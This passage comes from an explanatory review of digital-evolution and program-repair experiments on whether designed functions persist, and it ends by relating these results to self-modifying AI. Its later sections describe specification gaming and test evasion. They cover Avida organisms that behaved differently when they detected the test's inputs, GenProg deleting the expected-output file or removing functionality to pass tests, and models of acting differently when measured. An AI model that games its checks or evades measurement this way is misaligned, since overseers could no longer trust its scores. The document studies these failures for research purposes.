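To see how much of this was luck, Yedid started new populations from organisms that had survived the press. Some founders were ancestors of organisms that later regained EQU. Others came from the family in which EQU had first evolved, but could no longer perform it. EQU was quite likely to evolve again even from survivors of communities where it had not returned the first time, and the ancestors did not always do better than the other founders. So when a community failed to regain EQU, it was often by chance rather than because its survivors could no longer evolve it.

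When EQU returned, it often reused a substantial part of the old code, but the amount varied widely. Restoring the reward for a designed function may therefore restore the behaviour without restoring the original way of producing it. The function may also not return at all. EQU is a favourable case, because Avida's environment rewards simpler functions that evolution can build on. Lenski and colleagues' control runs, which rewarded only EQU, suggest that a complex function would be much harder to regain without those rewards.

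### A reward for programs that could not yet copy themselves

Avida's ancestor can already copy itself, so a new function only has to speed up reproduction. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, removed this advantage by starting with random code. Their July 2026 experiment had 524,288 32-byte programs written in the machine language of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided the programs among 32 grids and gave each grid a different polynomial to calculate.

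In each round, the system tests every program on three inputs. The probability of being selected to interact with another program is 1 for a program that gets all three right and 0.3 for one that fails. In some runs, this increase was smaller for solvers that took more steps. In an interaction, the system joins the two programs end to end, runs the combined code from the beginning and splits it back into two. A program reproduces only if its own code overwrites the other program with a copy of itself. Solving the task gives a program more opportunities to do this, but doesn't copy the program.

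Self-copying and correct solutions both evolved from the random code. The first successful copiers used a chain of instructions that copied two bytes at a time. The chain filled all 32 bytes of the program and left no room for solving tasks. As these programs spread, the number of tasks solved fell, although the reward for solving them had not changed. The number recovered when a shorter copier took over. It used a single Z80 instruction, LDIR, to copy a whole block of memory, so it needed only a few bytes and left the rest free for the task.

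A program that solved the task could get more than three times as many interactions as one that didn't, but if it had no room for copying code, it left no descendants and other programs overwrote it. The reward could maintain problem-solving only once a program could solve the task and copy itself in the same 32 bytes.

The reward also influenced how programs copied themselves. In runs without tasks, the compact copier still replaced the long one because it survived mutations better, but the replacement took longer. Cicala and colleagues then removed LDIR and two related instructions from the language. In runs with tasks, programs consistently evolved another compact copier, built around a loop that copied one byte at a time. Without tasks, this change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

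This is good evidence that a reward can favour a way of reproducing that leaves room for the rewarded function. It is weaker evidence that the reward kept the solutions in place afterwards, because the runs without tasks had no reward from the start. Testing that would require withdrawing the reward after the solutions had spread, as Ostrowski did with EQU, and counting how many programs could still solve their task.

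## What protects a function from being lost

Some of Ostrowski's populations kept AND and OR without being rewarded for them because both shared instructions with EQU. With this kind of genetic overlap, a mutation that damages one function tends to damage the other.

Experimenters have found three other things that can protect a function: a partner that responds to it, code that tolerates mutations, and a low mutation rate. In terms of the persistence condition, overlap and partners increase what an organism loses along with the function, while mutation-tolerant code and a low mutation rate reduce how often mutation destroys it.

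### Overlap with genes an organism needs

An Aevol genome is a string of 0s and 1s that the simulator reads in groups of three. The string 0110101 gives 011 and 010 if reading starts at the first digit, but 110 and 101 if it starts at the second. Two genes can therefore use the same digits, and changing the third digit alters both. Genes can also overlap on opposite strands of the simulated DNA, or share an operon, a stretch with one start signal and one stop signal, so that damage to either signal can affect every gene in between.

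Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic (2013), in *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation*, studied whether such links could protect a function that lowers the fitness of the organism performing it. Their organisms secreted a substance that spread across a grid and raised the fitness of every organism it reached, but making it lowered the producer's own fitness. "Cheats" that stopped secreting had an advantage because they avoided this loss and still benefited from their neighbours' output.

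To get strong cooperators, Frénoy and colleagues first evolved 50 populations in which the genes later used for secretion counted towards an organism's own fitness like any other gene. They then took the best organism from each population, reclassified half of its traits as secretion and made secretion reduce its fitness. Secretion fell sharply in every population descended from these 50 ancestors. Some ancestors consistently produced populations that secreted nothing, while the descendants of others kept secreting at a low level.

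Descendants kept more secretion when more of their ancestor's secretion genes overlapped or shared an operon with metabolic genes, which an organism uses to live and reproduce. How much the ancestor had secreted did not predict how much its descendants would keep. Frénoy and colleagues also made many random mutants of each ancestor and measured how often a mutation reduced secretion without harming metabolism. Such mutations, which produce successful cheats, were rarer in ancestors with more of these overlaps and shared operons.

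This evidence is correlational, because the ancestors also differed in other ways. A more direct test would take one cooperator, move its secretion genes away from its metabolic genes by hand, and evolve both the original and the altered version. A second experiment makes the explanation more plausible. Frénoy and colleagues started with organisms that did not secrete and let secretion evolve. When secretion greatly reduced fitness, secretion genes were most at risk of being lost, and they evolved more links with metabolic genes than metabolic genes had with one another. When secretion reduced fitness only slightly, this difference did not appear.

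### What happens when evolution can break the link

According to dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018), in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, a link of this kind stabilises cooperation only if mutation cannot break it. In their model, organisms live in groups of N. A producer pays a cost c to create a benefit b, which the whole group shares equally, including the producer. Relatedness, r, measures how much more genetically similar group members are than organisms picked at random. Selection favours production if

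r × b(N − 1)/N > c − b/N

The left side is the benefit to relatives, and the right side is the producer's net loss. If an organism that stops producing also loses a private function worth d, the right side falls by d.

In a group of ten with r = 0.5, a substance with b = 0.4 and c = 0.3 gives 0.18 on the left side and 0.26 on the right, so producers lose out to cheats. Linking production to a private function worth 0.4 lowers the right side to −0.14, and production persists. The same link would also preserve a poison that harms the whole group, including its producer. With b = −0.2 and c = 0.1, the left side is −0.09 and the right side, after subtracting 0.4, is −0.28. Overlap therefore does not specifically protect cooperation or anything else a designer might want.

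dos Santos and colleagues then ran simulations in which a mutation could separate the two functions. This mutation did not change the organism's behaviour, but a second one could then remove cooperation and leave the private function intact. Cooperation evolved only in the conditions where it would have evolved without any link, even though organisms without the private function could not reproduce at all. The link did slow the cheats down, because a cooperator's descendants needed two mutations instead of one to become successful cheats. There is a real example in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, where cheats have evolved that no longer make a shared product but keep a private function that used to come with it.

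This seems to conflict with the Aevol results. Dos Santos and colleagues suggest that Aevol's overlapping genes may have been unusually hard to separate, or that selection against secretion may have been weak. They add that separating the genes might have taken more than 2,000 generations or a population of more than 1,024 organisms. Under any of these explanations, the links in Aevol delayed the loss of secretion, but it is unclear for how long.

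### Separating AND and OR from EQU

Ostrowski and colleagues tried to break such links in Avida. They took two generalists whose descendants had kept unrewarded functions and disabled each instruction in turn to see which functions it affected. In the first generalist, EQU needed every instruction that OR needed, plus others. In the second, the same was true of OR and of AND.

They then rewarded one function and either ignored the other or took processor time away from organisms that performed it. Each row of the table covers 100 populations without this penalty and 100 with it.

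| Generalist | Rewarded function | Other function | Populations that lost the other function when it was ignored | Populations that lost it when it was punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | EQU | OR | 3 | 100 |
| First | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| Second | EQU | OR | 2 | 100 |
| Second | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| Second | EQU | AND | 1 | 47 |
| Second | AND | EQU | 100 | 100 |

Rewarding EQU preserved OR and AND because they shared instructions with EQU, so a mutation that broke either of them usually broke EQU too. Rewarding OR or AND did not preserve EQU, because mutations could destroy the extra instructions that only EQU needed. A designed function is therefore more likely to persist if it is a component of a rewarded function than if it is built on top of one.

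Even then, it is safe only while it is harmless. Once Ostrowski and colleagues punished OR, all 200 populations lost it and kept EQU.

AND was harder to remove than OR, and 53 of 100 populations still performed it at the end of runs in which it reduced their fitness. Each performance of EQU added 5 to an organism's processor-time multiplier, and each performance of AND subtracted 2. An organism that performed both 100 times had a multiplier of 500 − 200 = 300. Dropping AND alone would have raised it to 500, a gain of two thirds. The penalty for OR was larger, at 3 per performance, so dropping OR would have raised the multiplier from 200 to 500. This may partly explain why OR always disappeared and AND did not.

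The other reason is that few mutations could remove AND without breaking EQU. Ostrowski and colleagues examined the step at which AND disappeared in 46 of the 47 populations that lost it. In 44 of them, the mutations affected one or two of the same four positions in the program. In 27, two or more mutations occurred in the same copy, although only about 5% of mutated copies should have had more than one. The mutations were probably not beneficial alone, so a population had to wait for the right two to occur together.

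The overlap that preserved AND also limited how often programs performed EQU, the function that earned the reward. Populations that evolved with AND punished performed EQU 343 times per life cycle on average, compared with 261 in populations where AND was ignored. When Ostrowski and colleagues moved them to the environment that rewarded only EQU, they were also fitter than the populations that had evolved there. Without the penalty, most of the mutations that removed AND would have been harmful, which kept populations from reaching these better programs.

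### A partner that needs the function

In the experiment by Weigel and colleagues, a signal lasted if receivers preferred the best signallers. A partner that lives inside an organism can protect a function in a similar way. In *Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*, Kelley, Hillary and colleagues used a platform called Symbulation, which holds up to 10,000 host programs. Each host can contain one symbiont, a second program with its own code. The first hosts and symbionts both had hand-written code for the NOT function.

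When a host and its symbiont had performed the same function, the symbiont gave the host 75% of its processor time, and the simulator multiplied this amount by four. Each program got 16 processor steps per unit of time, so a matching symbiont gave up 12 and its host received 48. The host then had 64 steps, four times as many as it would have had alone.

Hosts could earn resources from only one function in their lifetime. A host earned 1 each time it performed NOT, 2 for AND, 4 for OR, 8 for XOR and 16 for EQU. All 50 populations without symbionts evolved NOR, XOR or both. With helpful symbionts, 48 of 50 evolved nothing more complex than NOT.

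The processor-time figures suggest why. A host that switched from NOT to AND would get twice the reward per performance but lose three quarters of its processor time, so its total reward would fall by about half. Switching to OR would leave its total reward roughly unchanged, before counting the extra steps OR takes. This is stabilising selection, which removes variants that depart from the current state.

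Kelley and colleagues also varied how much the symbionts gave and how much the simulator multiplied that amount. The third column of the table is calculated from these settings.

| Share of processor time given | Multiplier | Host's processor time relative to a host alone | Populations that stayed at NOT, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.75 times | 6 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 times | 9 |
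| 75% | 2 | 2.5 times | 14 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 times | 50 |
| 75% | 4 | 4 times | 48 to 50 in different sets of runs |

Hosts could still move beyond NOT, even with a very helpful symbiont, if other functions earned large enough rewards. When Kelley and colleagues doubled the rewards for every function except NOT and NAND, only two of 50 populations stayed at NOT. The protection also ended when they removed all symbionts a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through some runs. Each time, the hosts rapidly evolved more complex functions, even after long dependence on the symbionts.

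In the two populations whose hosts had switched to another function, the symbionts soon lost NOT as well, because it no longer helped their hosts. The symbionts also could not move to better-matched hosts. They had started with the ability to infect new hosts, but it decayed early on because hosts were already passing symbionts to their offspring.

A partner can also cause hosts to lose a function. In another experiment, every function earned the same reward, and populations without symbionts never evolved anything more complex than NOT. Kelley and colleagues gave other populations parasites that took 75% of a host's processor time if the host and parasite performed the same function. Many of these hosts escaped by evolving different functions, and 16 of 50 populations evolved EQU.

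The best result for a designer came when hosts could be rewarded for several functions at once. They kept NOT, which maintained the partnership, and also evolved complex functions. So a partner can preserve a designed function without preventing other improvements, as long as the organism doesn't have to give up one to get the other.

### Slower programs that survived mutation better

Mutational robustness reduces the chance that a mutation does harm. This matters most when mutations are common, because a program that copies itself quickly gains little if most of its offspring don't work.

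In 2001, Claus Wilke, Adami and their colleagues tested this in Avida. According to Caltech's announcement of the results, they evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors. The conditions were identical except that one population in each pair had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough.

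Suppose, for example, that a fast program makes 1.5 copies in the time a slow one makes one, and that each mutation has a 60% chance of ruining a copy of the fast program and a 20% chance for the slow one. If copies have U mutations on average, the share that still work is e^(−0.6U) for the fast program and e^(−0.2U) for the slow one.

| Mutations per copy (U) | Working copies of the fast program | Working copies of the slow program |
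|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The advantage switches at U = ln(1.5)/(0.6 − 0.2), or about one mutation per copy. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* uses the term "critical mutation rate" for this kind of threshold and reports that it also depends on population size, which the example ignores.

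Wilke and colleagues named the effect "survival of the flattest", after a picture in which height represents copying speed and neighbouring points represent similar programs. The fast program sits on a high, narrow peak, where most mutations sharply reduce copying speed. The slow one sits on a lower, flatter peak. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues against treating this as an alternative to survival of the fittest, because robustness is itself part of fitness. That correction is fair, since the slow program wins by leaving more working descendants, which is what selection favours.

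The effect also occurs outside Avida. Researchers have since extended the experiments to phage, viruses that infect bacteria. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports that lethal mutations became less common as a population of self-copying neural networks evolved at a high mutation rate.

This protection has serious limits for designed functions, however, because selection favours robustness only in code that affects reproduction. A useless function might survive longer if it happens to be in robust code, but selection will not make it more robust. High mutation rates can even work against what the designer wanted. If the designed goal in the 2001 experiment had been the fastest possible copier, raising the mutation rate would have defeated it in all 12 contests.

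Complex functions are also at a disadvantage because they usually depend on more instructions. Kelley and colleagues point out that simpler logic functions are more robust and quicker to perform. If a simple function earns the same reward as a complex one, selection for robustness will tend to favour the simple one, whichever one the designer intended.

Overlap protects a function by making mutations to it more damaging, but this also makes the whole program less robust. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* finds that digital organisms become more robust when their genes affect fewer traits and interact less. At a high mutation rate, selection for robustness might therefore break up the overlaps that protected a function.

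### When selection lowers the mutation rate

A function can also last because copying errors are rare. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, studied whether evolution would find the mutation rate that produces the most adaptation. They used Avida populations of 3,600 organisms, each with 100 instructions, and doubled an organism's speed for each logic function it performed, out of a possible 77.

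The researchers first tested 15 fixed mutation rates, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each. Populations reached the highest fitness at about 4.6 mutations per copy, a rate at which fewer than one copy in a hundred is exact.

They then let the mutation rate evolve. Whether populations started above or below the best rate of 4.6 mutations per copy, they ended far below it. Those that started at 10 fell past it, and those that started at 0.001 rose for a while but stayed at less than a hundredth of the best rate. Average final fitness, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was about 10¹⁴ times the ancestor's at the best fixed rate, compared with about 40,000 times in populations that had started with a high rate and 17 times in those that had started with a low one.

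To find out why, Clune and colleagues ran contests between organisms that were identical except for their mutation rates. In all 50 contests, organisms that never mutated eliminated those with the best long-term rate in fewer than 40 generations. Organisms that copied themselves accurately had fewer defective offspring, an immediate advantage. A higher mutation rate helped only once a useful mutation appeared, and the organisms that could have produced one were eliminated before that happened.

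Whether the mutation rate evolved too low depended on how hard it was to find improvements. Clune and colleagues built a simpler environment where they could control how many harmful steps a program had to take to reach a better version. With few or no such steps, populations evolved a mutation rate close to the best one. With more, the rate again evolved far too low. So we can't rely on selection to keep copying accurate when improvements are easy to find, which is also when the existing code is most likely to change.

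Low mutation rates make a large difference to functions that help only a little. Suppose a function depends on ten of the 100 instructions and fails if any of them changes. At 4.6 mutations per copy, errors destroy it in about 38% of copies, so by the persistence condition it must raise reproduction by about 61% to last. At a rate 100 times lower, it needs an advantage of only about 0.5%. In the runs by Clune and colleagues, selection for accurate copying would have protected a function like this much as deliberately locking the code would, although nobody locked it.

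However, accurate copying preserves mistakes and harmful functions along with useful ones. It also makes overlaps harder to break when breaking one takes two mutations in the same copy, because cutting the error rate to a tenth makes a particular pair of mutations about a hundred times rarer. In the Avida runs where AND was punished, 53 of the 100 populations still performed it, although the experimenters had set up the environment to remove it. A lower mutation rate would probably have left even more populations performing it.

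## Programs that met or evaded the test without serving its purpose

In the cases described so far, a designed function either lasted or disappeared, and an experimenter could tell which by checking whether organisms still performed it. Subversion, in which a program meets or evades the test without serving its purpose, is harder to detect because the official score stays high. The parasites in Tierra are not an example, since Ray had set no test for them to pass or evade.

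Lehman and colleagues collected many of the best-known cases by asking researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for stories about their own experiments. In most of these cases, a fitness function alone decides which programs reproduce, and the programs do not copy themselves. A program therefore gains as much from exploiting a loophole as from doing what the experimenter wanted.

### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

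In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published work on virtual creatures that evolved in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a simple neural network that turned its joints. The body and the network evolved together.

Sims wanted creatures that could travel across land, and scored each one by its average ground speed during a ten-second simulated life. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, instead of limbs for walking or crawling. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

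Height helped because a rigid tower that topples around its base moves its centre sideways by about half its height. If the score is the centre's average speed over ten seconds, a two-metre tower scores about 0.1 metres per second and a four-metre tower about 0.2. A tower also only has to be unstable to fall, while walking requires several joints to turn at the right times.

Sims fixed the measure by delaying the start of scoring. The simulator first switched off each creature's muscles and the ground's friction, then let the creature collapse until its centre of mass stopped sinking. Scoring began after that, so a tall creature could no longer score by falling over. Under the new rule, selection produced creatures that shuffled, crawled and hopped.

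Fixing a test can also create a new loophole. Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then switched to scoring how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored almost ten times as high without jumping. They had a heavy "head" on top of a long pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air. Sims had scored jumping by the height of whichever part was lowest at the time, which would have given a creature little credit for turning upside down.

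Other loopholes were in the simulated physics. Some of Sims's swimming creatures reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because the simulator made small errors in calculating fast movements that added up to free energy. The score measured speed correctly, so Sims had to correct the simulator.

### An empty list counts as sorted

GenProg is a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. Its users supply a set of tests, and the more tests a changed version passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. They wanted it to return all the numbers in the right order, but their tests only checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it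 had no numbers out of order.

The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. A test that supplies 3, 1, 2 and accepts only 1, 2, 3 would reject the empty list. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's creators, reports that adding more tests produced a better repair.

One of the first programs GenProg worked on was a small web server. Attackers could take control of it through POST, the command a browser uses to send data to a site. The five original tests covered functions such as fetching a page, but none required POST to work. GenProg closed the security hole by removing POST. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

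Some versions interfered with the scoring. One set of tests compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in a file. An evolved version deleted the file and output nothing, and the test counted this as a match. Lehman and colleagues report that the missing file also led to perfect scores for other programs in the population, so the researchers suddenly saw many perfect scores for programs that were plainly broken. Better tests alone would not have prevented the deletion, because the programs' access to the answers also had to be blocked. In another project, the researchers limited processor use to stop programs from running forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever instead, which used no processor time.

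Weimer suggests checking each test in advance by asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. For example, an empty program produces no output, so it would pass a test that only requires the output not to contain a certain error message.

### How Avida's organisms got past Ofria's test

A test can also fail because it is predictable. In one experiment in the collection, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They reassigned the objects at random every generation, so that a network would have to learn from the reward or punishment it received after eating. But they always presented food and poison alternately. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. They alternated between eating and not eating, which was always correct. Presenting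 the objects in random order solved the problem.

Ofria's rule in Avida deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent in a separate test. This rule was also predictable, but here an organism gained by appearing slow. The rule should have eliminated any mutant that gained a new rewarded task, because the reward would have sped up its copying. Mutants that were slower than their parents, or could not copy themselves at all, stayed in the population.

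The test gave every organism the same input numbers, while inputs in the population varied. Copying speeds rose despite the rule, and Ofria eventually found that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. A program that does not copy itself cannot copy itself faster than its parent did, so these organisms passed. In the population, where they received other numbers, they performed the rewarded tasks and copied themselves quickly.

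The published versions differ on what the organisms did during the test. In the earliest, in Discover, the organisms "stopped processing numbers". Ellefsen and Clune (2015) write in a magazine article, *The surprising creativity of digital evolution*, that the organisms gave wrong answers to logic problems. In the version by Lehman and colleagues, which Ofria co-wrote, the organisms appeared not to replicate at all. All three versions agree on the main point, that the organisms behaved differently when they received the test's numbers.

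### Why no one had to plan the evasion

Random mutation produced programs that responded to numbers in different ways, and the test removed only some of them. The evasion needed no decision by the organisms, although Ofria told Discover that they had decided to "play dead".

For example, suppose the first number in the test always ended in 0, while in the population half of the numbers ended in 0 and half in 1. A mutation that made a task depend on the last digit could then have one of these effects.

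| What the mutant does | Copying speed in the test | Result of the test | Copying speed in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs the new task on every input | Faster than its parent | Deleted | None, because it never gets there |
| Performs the task only if the number ends in 0 | Faster than its parent | Deleted | None, because it never gets there |
| Performs the task only if the number ends in 1 | Same as its parent | Kept | Faster about half the time |
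| Never performs the task | Same as its parent | Kept | Same as its parent |

Before the test, the third mutant has no advantage over the first two. It spreads because Avida deletes the others and because it then copies itself faster than the fourth. Later mutations could make the response more exact, for example by making it depend on several digits, so that the organism performed the task on nearly every input except those in the test. Each change would only have to help the organism in which it occurred, so behavior that looks like deception can evolve without foresight.

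The test may even have made the evasion very hard to lose once it had evolved. If Avida compared parent and offspring under the same test conditions, a parent that halted during the test had a measured speed of zero. Any mutant offspring that lost this response and copied itself during the test would then have appeared faster than its parent, and Avida would have deleted it. The published account doesn't specify how Avida measured the parent's speed, so this is only a possibility.

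### Random inputs and performing a task half the time

Ofria first tried to fix this by giving the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the population, so that organisms could no longer tell the two apart by their inputs. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising. The organisms now used the randomness in their inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that happened not to perform a task during the test could pass, and then perform it in the population.

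The following model is only an illustration, and Ofria did not fit it to any data. Suppose a mutant performs a new task with probability p. It fails the test if it performs the task there, so it passes with probability 1 − p. If it passes, its gain in the population is proportional to p. Its average gain, counting the cases where Avida deletes it, is then

average gain = g × p(1 − p)

where g is what an organism would gain by performing the task every time.

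| Probability of performing the task (p) | Chance of passing the test | Average gain, as a share of g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

The average gain is highest when p is one half. An organism that never performs the task always passes the test but gains nothing, and one that always performs it never passes. With the old fixed inputs, an organism could in principle pass every time and still perform the task every time in the population, for a gain of g. Random inputs reduce the best possible average gain to a quarter of g, which fits Ofria's experience that they helped but did not solve the problem.

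More tests would reduce the gain further but never to zero. If a mutant has to pass k independent tests, its average gain is g × p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest when p = 1/(k + 1). With nine tests, a mutant does best by performing the task a tenth of the time, for an average gain of about 4% of g.

The model averages over new mutants, but a population can descend from one lucky mutant, so the model does not predict that organisms will settle at performing a task half the time. An organism that performs a task 90% of the time passes only once in ten attempts, but if it passes, it can outcompete those that perform the task half the time. Lehman and colleagues mention 50% only as an example and do not report how often the organisms performed their tasks.

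Ofria finally stopped the increase in replication rates by measuring replication in the population itself. Avida tracked replication rates along each lineage and, during the run, eliminated any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer behave differently when measured, because Avida now measured them where they competed. An organism that performed a task often enough to gain from it also risked being deleted.

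When Ofria described the experiment to Discover in 2005, he said "I can't get them to stop adapting", and the article mentioned none of these repairs. According to the later account, he did achieve the designed goal of constant copying speed, but only after he stopped relying on a separate test.

### What the stories leave out, and a count from program repair

The evidence for Ofria's case is a first-hand account that matches the main features of what Ofria told Discover 13 years earlier. The account doesn't include the number of populations, how many of them evaded each version of the test, how long this took or the code that evolved, so the evasion might have happened in nearly every run or in only one. Avida is free to download, so another researcher could run the fixed-input test on a hundred populations and count how many evade it.

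The collection by Lehman and colleagues has the same weakness on a larger scale, because they chose its 32 stories from 90 submissions as "greatest hits". Researchers whose fitness functions had worked as intended also had little reason to submit a story. Some of the 32 don't describe failures. In one experiment, organisms had to follow a trail whose end they could not sense, and one organism evolved to count its steps and stop in exactly the right place. The collection shows that subversion can happen in many different systems, but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprises are common, although they also suggest a survey to find out how common.

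The ordinary scientific literature, by contrast, may underreport such failures. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers who find a faulty measure usually fix it and publish only the final experiment. The absence of these failures from published papers is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

Researchers have counted such cases in program repair. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches that GenProg had produced for 105 defects in real software.

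| GenProg's results | Defects, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Reported as repaired | 55 |
| At least one patch gave the correct output on every test | 18 |
| At least one patch was correct | 2 |

Most of GenProg's reported repairs gave wrong output even on some of the original tests. The scripts that ran these tests sometimes checked only whether the program had finished without signalling an error, not whether its output was right. Of the 110 patches that did give the correct output on every test, 104 amounted to deleting part of what the program did, and the empty list was an extreme example of this.

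The total of 105 defects is a little unfair to GenProg, because 36 of them were deliberate changes by developers, not bugs. But GenProg did poorly even on the 18 defects for which it had a patch that passed the tests, with a correct patch for only two. Although Qi and colleagues had built a rival system, they published test cases that expose the incorrect patches, so others can check their verdicts.

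A rival repair system, Kali, could do little except remove functionality. It found patches that passed all the tests for 27 defects, but correct patches for only three. Another system, RSRepair, made changes at random instead of evolving them, and 37 of its 44 passing patches also amounted to deletions. So evolution did not have to build up these loopholes step by step, because deleting code is an easy change and the tests often failed to detect what was missing.

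Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced no patches. This contradicts the impression left by Lehman and colleagues, who write that improving the tests or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to working programs in all of their GenProg examples. That may be true of those examples, but a better measure only excludes wrong results, and the search must also be able to reach a right one. GenProg's possible changes may not have included correct repairs for most of these defects. Its score also gave little guidance, because the faulty program usually failed only one test, and a partial repair would still fail that test and score no better.

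In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's creators (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) accept that passing the tests does not prove a repair correct, because a program can always satisfy a partial specification without satisfying the full one. They add that tests still guide newer repair systems, including those based on machine learning. But they also argue that deleting code can be a reasonable repair. In OpenLDAP, a program for managing directories of users, GenProg removed a faulty loop that attackers could use to make the service unavailable. The patch limited request tags, the numbers that identify types of request, to a maximum of 127. OpenLDAP defines only 30 of them, so in practice the patched program behaved just as it would have with the developers' own fix.

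## Whether findings about blind mutation apply to deliberate redesign

Neither Avida nor GenProg can predict what a change to a program will do. A self-modifying AI (one that changes its own code, memory, tools or weights, or designs its successor) might be able to predict this, and could then reject a change that threatened its goal before making it.

The case for extending the results from digital organisms to AI has four premises:

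1. An AI system's successors inherit most of its traits, with some variation.
2. Some of this variation affects the designed goal.
3. Selection does not reward the designed goal enough to remove the variants that lack it.
4. Nothing else stops those variants from arising or spreading.

If all four hold, the designed goal eventually decays or is subverted.

All four premises hold in some of the Avida experiments, such as the runs in which Ostrowski rewarded no functions and every population lost all of them. In AI, each premise is open to question, and "eventually" could mean a very long time. If only one copy in a billion loses an unrewarded function, half the population will still have it after almost 700 million generations.

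### How successors come to differ

Random copying errors are only one source of variation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses one simple model to compare evolution by selection alone with two faster processes. In each generation, the environment is in one of two states, and each organism bets on one of them. Only those that bet correctly have offspring. If the first state comes up 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members bet on it. A lineage whose members all bet the same way would die out the first time they were wrong.

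Lo and Zhao start with a population suited to a 40% chance of the first state and then raise the chance to 60%. Only one organism in 10,000 already has the behaviour suited to the new chance. They count the generations until the population has recovered 99% of the growth it lost.

| Process | How behaviour changes | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Organisms inherit behaviour unchanged, and selection favours the lineage that already has the right one | 145 |
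| Lamarckian | Organisms also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation, and pass on what they learned | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Organisms also generate variants of their behaviour, and an evaluator keeps the best | 6.2 with one variant, 3.9 with ten |

Selection alone is slow because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. Its growth advantage is about 8% per generation, so it needs about 114 generations to reach half the population. Learning avoids this delay because the poorly adapted organisms improve too.

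Avida and Tierra fit Lo and Zhao's Darwinian process, except that they also have mutation, which Lo and Zhao leave out. Continual training (further training of a deployed or already aligned model) is closer to the Lamarckian process, and an AI that proposes and tests changes to itself is closer to the agent-directed one.

Under Darwinian evolution, the long-run rate of adaptation depends on how much faster the better lineage reproduces. Under the other two kinds, the rate depends on how fast organisms learn and search, because learning soon removes most of the difference between lineages. Digital organisms are therefore a poor guide to how fast a self-modifying AI would change. In such an AI, what guides learning may matter more than which lineage reproduces fastest.

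### Copying errors are the easiest part to fix

*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether an institution such as a world government could keep its goals fixed for a very long time with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the same range of mental work as people. Part of their answer is that digital systems can almost eliminate accidental errors.

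The simplest method is to make several copies and take a majority vote. Suppose Avida did this at the error rate Lenski and colleagues used, and the vote never failed. The table shows how long an unrewarded function would last if it depended on 35 instructions.

| Copies compared | Chance that an instruction ends up wrong | Generations until half the population has lost the function |
|---|---|---|
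| 1 | 1 in 400 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 in 53,000 | About 1,100 |
| 5 | 1 in 6.4 million | About 130,000 |
| 11 | 1 in 9 trillion | About 180 billion |

Keeping eleven copies takes eleven times as much copying, but the function lasts about 20 billion times as long. Better methods need much less redundancy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that error-correcting codes can make errors in stored data arbitrarily rare while increasing storage by only a small constant factor. Protecting a computation of w steps from errors takes about w log w steps, which is feasible even for very long computations.

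These methods assume that the system stores discrete values, as almost all AI systems do, and that errors are independent. The second assumption fails if, for example, a meteor hits a computer and damages every copy on it. The remedy is to keep copies in many places and replace any that an accident destroys, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy them all.

Copying errors are an avoidable source of change in AI. Experimenters set a high error rate for Avida's organisms because a population that copied itself perfectly would never evolve anything new.

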